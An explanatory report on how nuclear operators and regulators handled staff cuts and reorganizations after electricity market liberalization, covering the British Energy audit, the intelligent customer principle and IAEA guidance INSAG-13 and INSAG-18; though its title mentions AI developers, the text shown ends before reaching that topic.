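# Managing organizational change in nuclear power after electricity liberalization, and what carries over to AI developers

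## Nuclear operators, their regulators and the opening of electricity markets

In the nuclear industry, managing organizational change means examining, before a company changes its structure, staffing, ownership or use of contractors, how the change could affect safety. The practice took shape in the 1990s and early 2000s, when governments were opening electricity supply to competition, often together with privatization. This report calls that process liberalization; American writers call it "deregulation" or "restructuring". Plant owners responded by cutting costs and staff. Safety regulators, who had long controlled changes to reactors and their equipment, came to see that a reorganization could weaken safety too.

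### How a nuclear plant earned its money

For most of the twentieth century an electric utility was a monopoly. In the United States a private company typically held an exclusive franchise for its area, had to serve every customer there, and charged rates that a state commission set. The commission worked from the company's costs. An encyclopedia article, *Regulation and Rates for Electricity*, gives the sum:

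required revenue = operation and maintenance + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital a utility has invested in its plants and lines, and the return on it pays lenders and shareholders. A utility that hired twenty more maintenance engineers could recover their salaries from customers if the commission judged the expense prudent. A new steam generator went into the rate base, and customers paid for it over a number of years. The US Energy Information Administration's *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry 2000* (2000) records that critics blamed this method for removing the incentive to run efficiently. Britain reached much the same result through public ownership. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board ran the power stations in England and Wales and passed its costs on to consumers.

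Under competition, a plant's income no longer depended on its costs. Thomas Murley explained in *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* (2001), written for the Nuclear Energy Agency, that an operator's only income in a fully competitive market is the prevailing price multiplied by the electricity it sells. If the price falls below the plant's costs, the owner bears the loss. An idle plant earns nothing, but its owner still has to pay most of the staff.

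Safety regulators did not set prices, but they had a direct interest in this change because the old system had kept operators solvent and able to pay for safe operation and, later, for dismantling the plant. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began re-examining its assumptions about licensees' access to money, according to its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation*.

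### Why staffing became a target

An owner who cannot set the price can sell more or spend less. Where an owner can save money depends on the kind of plant, and nuclear plants differ sharply in this from plants that burn coal, oil or gas. The figures below are for 1996 and come from the EIA's *Average Operating Expenses for Major U.S. Investor-Owned Electric Utilities, 1991 through 2002*. They are in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour and exclude the cost of capital.

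| | Nuclear | Fossil steam |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 9.47 | 2.25 |
| Maintenance | 5.68 | 2.49 |
| Fuel | 5.50 | 16.51 |
| Total | 20.65 | 21.25 |

The totals are close, but fuel makes up more than three quarters of the fossil figure and about a quarter of the nuclear one. The owner of a nuclear plant had already sunk the capital and could save only modestly on fuel. That left operation and maintenance, and about 67 percent of that spending was labour, by the estimate in the EIA's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Costs* (1995). Putting the two sources together gives labour's share of the running cost:

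(9.47 + 5.68) × 0.67 ÷ 20.65 ≈ 0.49

Labour made up roughly half the cost of running an American nuclear plant, though this figure is approximate because the labour estimate is a little older than the cost figures. A ten percent cut in the staff bill would have saved about one mill per kilowatt-hour, or five percent of the running cost. At a fossil plant with the same labour share, the same cut would have saved about one and a half percent. In a study that the EIA cited, plant operators made up only about 16 percent of nuclear staff and maintenance workers 47 percent, with the rest in security, administration and management. Large savings therefore had to come mostly from staff outside the control room.

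Owners could also lower their cost per kilowatt-hour by selling more electricity. If a plant runs at 75 percent of its full annual output and its operation and maintenance cost 15.15 mills per kilowatt-hour, raising output to 85 percent with the same staff and budget would cut that cost to about 13.4 mills. This gives an owner a commercial reason to look after the equipment, because a breakdown stops the income. The EIA found some support for this in data from 1975 to 1992, when most utilities still had regulated rates. Utilities spent more on operation and maintenance when replacement power was more expensive, which made an outage cost them more. But the same motive can lead an owner to shorten maintenance shutdowns, or to put off a shutdown while prices are high.

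Competition may help safety in some ways and harm it in others. The NEA reported better planning of shutdowns and better day-to-day management at some plants, but substantial staff reductions and greater use of less skilled contractors at others. In 2001 it thought it was too early to judge whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

### How the markets opened

Britain moved early, breaking up the Central Electricity Generating Board under the Electricity Act of 1989 and selling most of the resulting companies to the public in 1990 and 1991. The government had meant to sell the nuclear stations too, but held them back late in the process because nobody could settle what their waste and dismantling would cost. Two state companies, Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear, took them over. Nuclear Electric was still partly shielded from the market price, because a levy of roughly ten percent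 on electricity from fossil fuels supplied over half of its revenue in 1990, according to the NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 study by Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues. In July 1996 the government privatized the eight more modern stations as one company, British Energy, whose staff cuts later prompted safety inspectors to investigate. The oldest stations, known as Magnox after the alloy around their fuel, stayed in public hands.

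Norway opened its electricity market in 1991. Sweden, which got about half of its electricity from nuclear power, joined Norway in a common power exchange in 1996, and Finland followed in 1998. A European Union directive of December 1996 required most member states to open part of their markets by February 1999.

The United States opened its retail electricity markets state by state. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 allowed federal regulators to make utilities carry competitors' power over their lines, and a federal order in 1996 made this a general requirement. California introduced retail competition in 1998. By July 2000, the EIA counted 24 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had passed laws or orders to restructure the industry. Utilities were also selling their power stations or moving them into unregulated subsidiaries on an unprecedented scale, involving about 22 percent of US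 utility generating capacity since late 1997. British Energy was among the buyers of American nuclear plants, through a joint venture called AmerGen.

### Licensees, regulators and the safety case

The licensee, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site or plant, is responsible for its safety. Britain applied this principle strictly. In 1996 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated through its Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, licensed British Energy's two operating subsidiaries and not the parent company, because the law required the user of a site to hold the licence. The inspectors explained their reading of "user" in a 1999 audit of British Energy, which an American anti-nuclear group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), later filed in a US licensing dispute. Under this reading, the user had to control the site day to day and manage the plant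 through its own staff. A licensee could hire contractors, but it could not pass its legal liability to them. The size and skill of its workforce therefore affected whether it was fit to hold a licence.

A British licensee needs a safety case to operate a plant. This is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The closest American counterpart is the Final Safety Analysis Report. The Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report* (1998) describes how a safety case failed at the Trawsfynydd station in Wales. The station's steel reactor vessels had received more than twice the neutron irradiation of any others of their type, and irradiation makes steel brittle. Nuclear Electric argued that the vessels were still sound, but the inspectors rejected the case because it extrapolated from too few material tests. Producing the missing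 data would have cost more than the company thought the station was worth, and in 1993 it announced that the station would close.

American practice relies more on the licensing basis, meaning the commitments, analyses and conditions on which the regulator granted the licence. The legal definition, in *§ 54.3 Definitions* of the online federal code (eCFR), covers the NRC requirements that apply to a particular plant and the licensee's written commitments for meeting them, including all later amendments. A commitment made to the NRC in a formal letter can therefore bind a licensee for decades.

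The two terms reflect two styles of regulation. The British inspectorate set goals. Each licensee wrote its own safety standards and had to show that they brought the risk as low as was reasonably practicable, and the inspectors judged the result against published principles. They also gave or withheld permission at important points, such as the restart of a reactor. The NRC inspected plants against much more detailed rules. It also had about 17 staff per reactor, compared with about six in Britain, where inspectors also oversaw fuel plants and weapons facilities. In the NRC study, Bier and colleagues suggested that Britain's lighter style grew out of more cooperative relations between inspectors and companies.

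A prescriptive regulator can set staffing numbers, as the NRC does for the licensed operators on a shift. The Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, declined in 1998 to set a fixed limit on staff reductions. It held that a safe level depended on the remaining skills and the needs of the site, and that the licensee had to justify each cut. This approach suits plants that differ from one another, but it makes inspectors depend on the quality of the licensee's justifications.

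### The international bodies

Licensing is a national power that no international organization in this field holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is part of the United Nations system. It publishes safety standards and sends review teams to countries that invite them, but its member states decide whether to write the standards into their own rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts, advises the IAEA. Its 2003 report, INSAG-18, became the main international guidance on organizational change.

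The NEA, in Paris, is smaller. It belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and had 27 member countries in 2001. Its Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities brings together senior national regulators to compare experience. The committee took up electricity competition early, and the NEA (1998) announced in July of that year that the regulators' major challenge would be to keep economic pressure from eroding safety. The committee took no position on competition itself. Four years later, the IAEA's deputy director general, Taniguchi (2002), was still asking in *Safety and Deregulation* whether plant performance and safety would continue to improve together.

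### What regulators already controlled, and what they did not

Nuclear operators had long followed a fixed routine for changing equipment. To replace a cooling pump with a different model, for example, an engineer writes a proposal that describes the change, gives the reason for it and works out its effect on the safety case. The company then grades the proposal by how much harm the change could cause if it were badly conceived or badly carried out. Replacing a minor part gets a brief check, while any change that could disable emergency cooling gets the fullest scrutiny.

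People outside the design team review the work. At both of British Energy's licensees, the health and safety division was separate from the engineers who wrote the safety cases. A manager with the right authority approves the change, and for the most serious grades of change the regulator can require its own agreement before work starts. In the United States, the licensee formally evaluates whether it may proceed alone or must first ask the NRC. Afterwards, the company corrects its drawings, procedures and safety documents so that later engineers know what equipment is installed.

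Reorganizations usually did not go through such a routine. A company could merge two engineering departments, or let its only specialist in some part of the reactor retire, with only the approval of its finance and personnel managers. Regulators did examine the organization when a plant changed hands. Before British Energy's companies received new licences in 1996, they had to describe in writing how they would meet their duties. Rules also covered training and the qualifications of people in safety posts. But the rules applied to individuals and the licensing review applied to a single moment, so a company could satisfy both while a long series of departures reduced its expertise.

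The safety case offered little protection here. It depends on operators responding correctly to alarms, technicians carrying out inspections, and someone on the staff understanding the calculations. When the person who understands them leaves, part of the safety argument may no longer hold, even though the equipment, the drawings and the document itself have not changed.

British site licences carried 35 standard conditions at the time of the 1999 audit. One governed modifications to plant, but none dealt specifically with changes to the licensee's structure or resources. The Health and Safety Executive had maintained in August 1998 that its existing powers were enough to regulate staff cuts, but less than two years later it had added a thirty-sixth condition for that purpose.

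## How staff cuts weakened safety capability at British Energy

Between August 1998 and the introduction of the new licence condition, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate audited British Energy to assess how staff cuts had affected its ability to run its plants safely. The inspectors visited in the spring of 1999, and the Health and Safety Executive published their report on 27 January 2000 (Hansard, 2000). In the full text, which the Nuclear Information and Resource Service filed, the inspectors say that a cost programme had weakened safety work at the company, although its staff took safety seriously.

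### The size of the cuts

British Energy had two licensees: Nuclear Electric, with six stations in England, and Scottish Nuclear, with two in Scotland. They were renamed British Energy Generation Limited and British Energy Generation (UK) Limited in January 1999, but this section uses the older names because they are easier to tell apart. Nuclear Engineering International's *Making change effective*, an account from the company's side, reports that staff numbers had already fallen by 23 percent by 1994–95, well before privatization. Atomic Insights' *In the News* (1996) reported that the newly privatized company announced another round of staff cuts on 9 October 1996.

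British Energy planned to cut 1,460 jobs over three years, leaving 4,800, according to The Independent's *British Energy under fire over 1,400 job cuts*. About 800 were operating jobs at the stations, roughly 100 at each, and 660 were in support. The company's centre at Barnwood in Gloucestershire would lose 450, more than any other site. British Energy expected the cuts to cost £100 million once and save £50 million a year. Nuclear Electric called its programme Vision 2000, and Scottish Nuclear called its programme Route 21. In November a minister relayed to Parliament the company's assurance that the cuts would "in no way compromise" its commitment to safety (Hansard, 1996).

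Later accounts give different totals for the jobs lost, mainly because some describe the plan and others describe what had happened by a certain date. The plan implies a starting workforce of about 6,260 and a cut of 23 percent. Jupe (2010) refers to that plan in *The Privatization of British Energy* when he writes of 1,500 jobs, or over 20 percent of staff. By mid-1999 the company employed about 5,100 people, according to the NRC study by Bier and colleagues, which is about 1,160 (19 percent) fewer than at the start. This fits both the "just over 1,000 jobs" that a minister reported to Parliament in January 2000, according to Hansard, and the 20 percent that campaigners took from a leaked draft of the audit.

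### Why the inspectorate ordered an audit

When the inspectorate relicensed the stations in 1996, it decided to check later whether the companies had enough staff in certain specialisms and how far they relied on contractors. In 1997 and early 1998, inspectors examined how both licensees were managing the cuts. They found the procedures generally acceptable if managers applied them rigorously, but had doubts about applying them to teams that were already small. They planned to return late in 1998.

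British Energy then asked to merge the technical teams of its two licensees on 1 January 1999, as a trial run for a single licence. Late in the talks it disclosed that commercial obstacles could delay the single licence for years, but it still wanted to merge the teams. The inspectorate let it combine the boards and some functions that did not affect safety, but would not agree to the rest until it had carried out an audit.

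By then the inspectors were also unhappy with the quality of recent periodic safety reviews, in which a British licensee re-examines a whole plant about every ten years. The licensees were late with plant improvements promised in those reviews, could not commit to longer-term research, and sometimes gave poor technical advice. Inspectors had followed up each problem separately, but began to suspect a common cause because the problems were so frequent and consistent. As recently as August 1998, the Health and Safety Executive had written that experience since privatization showed no decline in safety standards.

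### What the inspectors did

A core team of eleven inspectors, with help from colleagues, visited Nuclear Electric's technical centre at Barnwood in March 1999 and Scottish Nuclear's at East Kilbride in April. In May they visited some of the main contractors, which let them see each working relationship from both sides. They held over 250 confidential interviews and checked what people told them against company documents. They wanted to find out whether the cuts had reduced the licensees' ability to perform safely, and to set a baseline for judging later changes, starting with the merger.

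The inspectors acknowledged that any audit is a sample. They interviewed everyone at some levels and a cross-section at others, and they looked at only a few records of individual departures. They judged their findings against published standards for a licensee, so the audit does not measure how much capability each round of cuts had removed. Staff who feared for their jobs also had a reason to stress how busy they were, though the company's incomplete overtime records also suggested that they were busy.

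The audit also concentrated on the technical centres, where engineers maintain the safety cases, rather than the power stations. A company representative told Bier's team in January 2000 that station staffing was essentially the same as before privatization. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove about 100 operating staff from each station, and the audit does not resolve the discrepancy.

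### How fewer staff led to more work

Managers based both programmes on a forecast that a private company would do less engineering work, for instance on plant modifications, and so would need fewer engineers. Nuclear Electric called this "doing less, with less". British Energy gave Bier's team several reasons for its forecast. Britain had failed to win a contract to build a reactor in Taiwan, which put the export programme on hold. The company also expected few further modifications to its gas-cooled reactors and thought that merging the technical teams would save effort. Many people also believed that the old state generating board had been inefficient.

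Nuclear Electric's workload did not fall as expected, but the staff left anyway. The company had badly underestimated the follow-up work from the periodic safety reviews, and the reorganization created extra tasks. Scottish Nuclear forecast its planned work more accurately and kept staff until that work had fallen. But it had allowed far too little for unplanned work, and some of its staff were also overloaded.

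Nuclear Electric filled the gap with contractors, including some former staff who had just left with severance payments. An experienced engineer who returns as a contractor still has the same knowledge, but staff now have to specify, supervise and check the work. In some key safety areas, the remaining staff had to do this on top of their own safety work.

An invented example shows how the numbers can turn out. Ten engineers do 10 person-years of work a year. Their company expects the work to fall to 7 and releases three of them, but the work falls only to 9.5. Seven people remain, and the company hires contractors to cover the other 2.5. Suppose that each contractor does one person-year of work but takes up 0.2 of a staff member's time. Each contractor then adds a net 0.8, so the company needs

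2.5 ÷ 0.8 = 3.125 contractors

Supervising them takes 3.125 × 0.2 = 0.625 person-years, which leaves the staff able to do only 6.375 of the 9.5 person-years of work themselves. The company now pays for 10.125 people, slightly more than before the cuts, and its own staff do about two thirds of the work instead of all of it.

The result depends on how much supervision the work needs. British Energy told Bier's team that it might use thirty contractors for each member of staff on routine testing during a shutdown, but far fewer on innovative and technically demanding work. If one person can supervise thirty contractors, each contractor takes up about 0.03 of a staff member's time. The table changes only that figure in the invented example.

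| Staff time per contractor | Contractors needed | Person-years done by staff | Staff share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 47% |

Staff have to work overtime when the company hires too few contractors. With only two, the team completes 8.6 of the job's 9.5 person-years in normal hours, and the seven staff must each work about 13 percent extra to cover the other 0.9. If they do not record those hours, the company's figures show 8.6 person-years for a job that took 9.5, and its next staffing plan starts from a number that is too low.

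The inspectors found that some staff at both licensees were working a lot of overtime or unpaid extra hours, and that the records did not show all of it. Nuclear Electric knew that its staff were under-reporting their hours, against company policy, but the inspectors doubted that it could tell by how much. They called Scottish Nuclear's staffing decisions suspect because the company could not foresee its workload even two or three years ahead and did not know how much effort its current staff were putting in.

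The merger was about to increase the workload. Few people below senior level seemed to know what new duties they would have. Most work programmes included no time for the merger, not even for travel between Gloucester and East Kilbride.

### Skills that one person held

Hiring can reduce overtime, but specialist nuclear knowledge takes years to build. The inspectors' overriding concern was that neither licensee had clearly defined which skills it had to keep in-house. Nuclear Electric had no formal process for working out this minimum, so it had been cutting staff without knowing how far it could safely go.

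Nuclear Electric had only one expert left in each of several technical fields. The inspectors called these people singleton experts. When a singleton expert leaves or falls ill, nobody in the company can properly check a contractor's work in that field or train a successor. Some had already left for other jobs, and Nuclear Electric had struggled to find replacements with nuclear experience. Bier and colleagues compared the problem with the single-failure rule for equipment, which requires each safety function to survive the failure of any one component.

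Scottish Nuclear had made more progress. It kept a register of technical roles and the people with the qualifications and experience to fill them. The inspectors welcomed the register, which also revealed gaps in staffing. Some roles had only one employee, usually with contractors as backup. Others had only contractors, and at least one had nobody. The company aimed to have two people for every role, at least one of them an employee, and the inspectors regarded even that as a bare minimum. They also found that sections used different criteria for adding people to the register, and that the company had no procedure for removing people who no longer practised the relevant skill.

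### The intelligent customer

The inspectorate held that a licensee that buys in expertise must still be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to specify, understand and judge the work that others do for it. This has little to do with skill in negotiating contracts. A licensee cannot pass its legal liability to contractors, so its own staff have to understand the safety case, including what is missing from it.

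The inspectorate had explained the idea in an earlier audit of Dounreay, a nuclear research site in Scotland. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Dounreay, had cut its workforce from about 13,600 to 8,300 between 1988 and 1993, and later hired contractors to manage work as well as do it. According to the NRC study, the inspectors concluded that the authority had in effect handed control of safety to its contractors.

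An appendix to the British Energy audit report suggests testing whether a team is an intelligent customer by asking whether it could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and when it last did such work. The inspectors asked about recent practice because they thought experts lose important detail without hands-on work. A team that only reads contractors' reports may therefore become worse at judging them. For the same reason, the inspectors wanted in-house staff to take part in research and do the original thinking about their plants' particular hazards. This makes it harder to decide how large a team should be, because people who keep up their own expertise have less time to supervise others, and the team needs some spare capacity for the unexpected.

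British Energy did poorly by this standard. Neither licensee had a policy on when to use contractors or for what kind of work. At Nuclear Electric, the inspectors found only one manager who had a formal written description of any part of the intelligent customer role. They were especially wary of the closest relationships with contractors. Nuclear Electric had long-term "partners", one of which was subcontracting some of its work on structural integrity. The inspectors asked for an urgent review of whether this was appropriate and whether everyone doing the work had the right qualifications. Scottish Nuclear had "satellite offices", an arrangement that let it choose who worked on its contracts. This helped keep quality consistent, but contractors were filling a growing share of the roles on the register.

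In 1998 the Health and Safety Executive expected few problems from a contractor that specialized in nuclear work and had a long-term relationship with the licensee. But the audit points to a risk in such a relationship. If a contractor knows the plant well, the licensee's managers have less reason to keep the same knowledge on their own staff, and the licensee's engineers get fewer chances to develop it.

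The planned merger raised a similar problem between the two licensees. An engineer employed by Scottish Nuclear might advise a Nuclear Electric station, which would still need its own staff to judge the advice. The inspectors thought the simplest solution was to form a single licensee after all.

### How the change procedure lost its force

British Energy had created a procedure in 1996, in response to the inspectorate's concerns, to prevent staff cuts from weakening safety capability. Before anyone left on voluntary severance, managers had to complete a set of "enablers", the actions required before a change could go ahead. The most important was to show that the workload had fallen or that the company no longer needed the role. In exceptional cases, managers could instead compensate by, for example, deferring work, delaying the departure, giving the duties to someone else or hiring a contractor.

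At Nuclear Electric these exceptions became normal practice. Managers also loosened the enablers, so that "provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training". Under the original wording, a person had to stay until a trained replacement was ready, which anyone could check. The looser wording set no end point, so the person could leave before the training had finished or even started. The inspectors found commitments that managers had still not signed off long after someone had left. In other cases managers approved a release after the person had gone, with some of the enablers still incomplete. Scottish Nuclear had also relaxed some enablers, but it had kept its rule about waiting for the work to fall.

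The inspectors saw too few records to show how common this was. But they objected to the procedure itself, as well as to how managers used it, because it could leave only one person with a scarce skill. A likely weakness is that managers considered departures one at a time, so each could look acceptable even when earlier departures had already reduced staff in the same field.

Part of British Energy's explanation was that it had a duty to the people leaving. It had made severance agreements early to give them time to find other jobs. When the workload didn't fall as expected, many had already found one, and the company felt bound to honour its agreements. It encouraged some of those with needed skills to stay a little longer and used contractors to cover the shortfall. The company told Bier's team that it had prepared these countermeasures in advance and that they had worked.

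The company and the inspectors were partly judging different things. Contractors could get the work done, so by that standard the fallback may well have succeeded, but the inspectors were asking whether the licensee still understood the work. They accepted the use of contractors as an exceptional measure, but routine use let managers release staff without ever meeting the original condition.

Nuclear Electric's health and safety division, which should have noticed the loss of capability, was short-staffed too. The inspectors told the company to give the division enough staff to assess safety cases independently, and to make sure that its site inspectors could cope without excessive overtime. They also wanted a different branch of the division to monitor staff changes in engineering and to have the resources to do it.

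### The leaked draft

Some of the most striking claims about the audit come from a draft that the inspectors wrote for discussion with the company. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that someone leaked it to the Sunday Times in 1999. Friends of the Earth passed a copy to American campaigners. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, the draft listed fields in which the company had only one expert, including irradiation embrittlement, graphite, fire and radiation chemistry, and the company had no expert in severe accidents. The group also reported overtime of 60 percent in some divisions.

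The newspaper claimed that Sizewell would have nobody qualified to deal with a severe accident. British Energy dismissed this as "nonsense" and said the draft was about technical support staff, not staffing at particular plants. The inspectorate described the draft as a working document.

The final report has no such list and no overtime percentages, but it supports part of what the campaigners reported. It mentions "the one remaining expert" in graphite. It recommends that Nuclear Electric strengthen its expertise in graphite, severe accidents and criticality (the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction), put more resources into fire protection, and "recover" its in-house capability in radiation chemistry.

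In the final report, the inspectors found no sign that anyone was suppressing safety issues, and they cited cases in which the company had delayed commercially attractive work to finish safety projects. These findings do not support the harsher language of the draft, which the Nuclear Information and Resource Service quoted in a press release as describing a "widespread attitude" that threats to electrical output came first and that less immediate safety work could wait.

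The campaigners said that the final report confirmed the draft's conclusions but left out much of the detail. The inspectors may have dropped some passages because the company showed that those passages were wrong, so the draft is weak evidence for anything missing from the final report. Bier and colleagues used both versions, so their summary should also be read with some care.

### Stopping the cuts

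The inspectors required both licensees to stop cutting staff until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their change procedures would not harm safety. In some areas the inspectors wanted more staff. The audit report lists 103 recommendations, the same number given in press accounts. Of these, 65 are listed under Nuclear Electric and 34 under Scottish Nuclear, two concern the merger, and two required action plans within four weeks.

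The same report also lists many good practices. The inspectors thought highly of the experienced staff they met. Some managers had argued successfully for smaller cuts in their areas, and Nuclear Electric had enlarged its graphite team. Some groups told the inspectors that the cuts had made them more efficient and improved how they coordinated work during shutdowns.

The inspectors also judged that the problems they had found did not threaten the immediate safety of the operating stations but were significant over the medium to long term. Losing people who understand the safety case matters most when something new happens, such as an unexpected defect or a mistake in a contractor's analysis, and by then it may take years to train a successor. Senior inspectors told Bier's team that the effects of staff cuts could take a long time to appear and that lost functions could be hard to restore.

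The usual plant statistics may give little warning of weakened safety capability. British Energy's rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell slightly in 1997–98, while the cuts were under way. The inspectors did not claim that the cuts had caused any particular incident, but they told Scottish Nuclear to review the incidents at its stations during the cuts and determine whether lost knowledge had contributed to them.

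British Energy later revised its change procedure and work planning, but the inspectorate wanted to see them work in practice before it allowed further cuts among safety-related staff. When the inspectorate reported on progress, it had formally closed six of the 103 recommendations and was still refusing those cuts, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

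## How the international guidance developed and what INSAG-18 asks

In October 1999, INSAG issued advice on keeping a nuclear plant safe while its owner reorganizes. The advice took up about two pages of the IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), or INSAG-13, a wider report on how companies manage safety. Inspectors had visited British Energy by then, but their audit had not yet been published. Four years after INSAG-13, the panel covered the subject in a separate report, the IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), or INSAG-18. In 2006 the IAEA added a short version of the idea to its safety standards, which, like the two reports, are not national law.

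### INSAG-13: a safe structure and a safe transition

INSAG advised companies to assess organizational changes in advance, as they already did with engineering changes, and to match the depth of each assessment to the possible effect on safety.

The panel had the recent wave of staff cuts and restructuring in mind. It thought such changes could make a plant safer or less safe, depending largely on how the company planned and introduced them. Better maintenance planning, for instance, can shrink the backlog of repairs, which reduces equipment faults and demands on the safety systems. Pressure to shorten a refuelling shutdown can have the opposite effect if it leads staff to examine the equipment less thoroughly and make short-term repairs. The plant may later have to shut down unexpectedly, and the company then loses the time it tried to save.

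INSAG also described workers who break safety rules because they think they are helping the company save money. This can happen without a manager ordering it, so the panel wanted managers to tell staff plainly that it was unacceptable.

For any change that could significantly affect safety, INSAG-13 asks the company to assess both the final structure and the transition to it. The final structure needs enough trained and competent people in every area critical to safety, and everyone's role has to be clear. The company should work out what retraining each new role requires, especially if outsiders will take over work from its own staff. During the transition, the company has to keep its existing expertise until the training is complete, and people must still know who is responsible for what. If the transition departs significantly from the plan, the company should review it again.

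A reorganization can pass one of these assessments and fail the other. Suppose a company merges two teams of four engineers into one team of six, and two of the six need nine months of training to take over work from the engineers who are leaving. The new team may be adequate once the training is over. But if the departing engineers go after three months, part of their work will have no one on staff who can do it for the next six months. A reviewer who saw only the final organization chart would miss this. Nuclear Electric made such gaps possible when it stopped requiring a trained replacement before it released someone.

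INSAG also asked for an implementation plan for significant changes. The plan should include safety checks as the change proceeds and describe the circumstances that would call for countermeasures. Some changes may need independent review inside the company. The regulator should know enough about the changes to make its own assessment and intervene if it concludes that safety is in jeopardy. But INSAG did not want regulators to run the operator's safety management or prescribe its form in detail, because that could weaken the operator's own responsibility.

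The panel expected morale to suffer if staff did not understand or accept a change. It recommended involving staff and their representatives in the planning, partly to win their commitment and partly because they could spot new problems as they arose.

### Five stages of decline

A company that cuts staff may lose people who would notice that safety was getting worse. INSAG-13 warned that the early signs of decline are ambiguous, and that a plant often has serious problems by the time they are clear. It described five stages through which safety typically declines.

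| Stage | Events at the plant | How managers and staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Over-confidence | Good past performance | They take praise from outside reviewers as proof that all is well |
| 2. Complacency | Minor events begin | They do too little to find out what the events mean, delay or cancel some improvements and let oversight weaken |
| 3. Denial | Minor events multiply and more significant ones begin | They treat the events as isolated, tend to reject internal audit findings and leave corrective actions unfinished |
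| 4. Danger | A few potentially severe events | They dismiss criticism from auditors and regulators as biased, and oversight staff are often afraid to bring bad news |
| 5. Collapse | The problems are obvious to everyone | Managers are overwhelmed and usually lose their posts, and the company has to pay for a major recovery programme |

INSAG wanted companies to recognize a decline after the first two stages, or early in the third at the latest. After that, the evidence grows stronger but managers become less willing to believe it. The panel therefore recommended regular reviews by experienced people from other plants, in addition to a company's own assessments.

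The sequence is a generalization from experience. INSAG did not report how many plants followed it, how long each stage lasted or how many plants recovered early, so nobody can use it to predict when a plant will get into trouble. British Energy fits it only partly. Its health and safety division was short-staffed, which resembles the weakened oversight of the second stage, but the inspectors found no sign that anyone was suppressing safety issues.

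Statistics can help to detect a decline. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, used ten main indicators, including unplanned automatic shutdowns, workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate. INSAG thought that worsening trends in a few of these gave managers a useful early warning. Most of them record past results, however, and averaging delays the signal further. If minor events double from four a month to eight, a twelve-month rolling average will have reached only five after three months:

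(9 × 4 + 3 × 8) ÷ 12 = 5

For this reason, measures of the work itself may reveal trouble sooner. The panel's examples included the maintenance backlog, repairs that staff have to redo, and training completed on time. It also encouraged companies to welcome a rise in reports of near misses, which often reveal the precursors of more serious accidents. A manager who rewards low numbers of reports may discourage people from reporting.

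### Between the two INSAG reports

By this time governments were discussing liberalization as a safety issue too. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, meet to review one another's performance. At their first review meeting, in April 1999, they named electricity market deregulation among the outside factors that could significantly affect safety, according to the IAEA's *Topical Issues in Nuclear Safety*, the proceedings of its September 2001 conference in Vienna. They also named the difficulty of maintaining competence in companies, regulators and research institutions.

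Two publications in 2001 developed the subject for different readers. The IAEA's *Managing Change in Nuclear Utilities* (TECDOC-1226) gave senior managers 64 pages of principles and practical guidance on carrying out change, based on what companies and regulators in many countries were already doing. The NEA's report on competition in electricity markets, written mainly for national safety authorities, was about the market that was driving so many companies to change at once. It opened with the observation, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, that "virtually all nuclear operating companies" felt pressure to cut costs and produce more electricity.

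The NEA's regulators had already concluded in 1998 that they would have to adapt to a more market-oriented industry and that this would affect their working relationships with operators. Nuclear Engineering International found no opposition to liberalization within regulatory bodies, and quoted the view that what mattered was how licensees became "lean and mean", not whether they did.

Participants at the Vienna conference went further and suggested that liberalization might improve safety, but only where people recognized that good business results follow from good safety performance. That condition is hard to meet. British Energy's staff took safety seriously, but the company still cut the expertise its safety cases depended on.

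### What INSAG-18 asks of boards, executives and regulators

INSAG-18 is 12 pages long. INSAG wrote it for board members and senior executives, who decide on a change, put it into effect and answer for the overall safety of an installation, and also for senior regulators. The earlier INSAG-13 was primarily for managers and others who organize and carry out safety-related work at power stations.

With this choice of readers, INSAG-18 places the responsibility with the people who set the savings target. A station manager often learns of a staff cut after the company has decided how much to save. The manager can argue over which posts to keep, as some of British Energy's managers did successfully, but has little say over the total. An assessment that begins after the board has announced a target is likely to influence how the company makes the cut more than whether it makes one.

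INSAG wrote that the nuclear industry was going through "a period of unprecedented change", which it traced to the political and business environment and to the industry's own efforts to become more competitive. A board controls some of these changes, such as how many engineers to release and how quickly, but not others, such as whether its government opens the electricity market. INSAG called it "absolutely essential" to maintain very high standards of safety both during an organizational change and afterwards, and it made no exception for changes that come from outside.

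That repeats INSAG-13's distinction between the transition and the final structure, but INSAG now applied it to all the elements that make up the industry, not just the licensee. A licensee that moves work to a contractor also depends on the contractor's organization, and a reorganization there could affect the plant even if the licensee's own structure stays the same.

INSAG-18 asks boards and executives to understand how and why a change could make it harder to maintain a high level of safety, and then to control that effect. INSAG again used the established method for managing engineering changes as its model. It presented this control as a way to "reap all the benefits of change", and did not ask boards to avoid reorganizing.

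Senior regulators, in INSAG's account, act on behalf of the public and make sure that boards and executives meet their responsibilities for safety. A regulator who follows this advice has to deal with a company's top management as well as inspect its power stations. In INSAG-13 the panel had given companies a list of questions for judging themselves, and several of them suit a conversation with a board:

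- Do the most senior people have the experience and knowledge to manage the safe operation of a nuclear utility?
- Does the company have a process for organizational change that maintains safety standards during and after the change and keeps the regulator informed?
- Has it told staff how their responsibilities will change?
- Has it chosen indicators to monitor the effects of the change?

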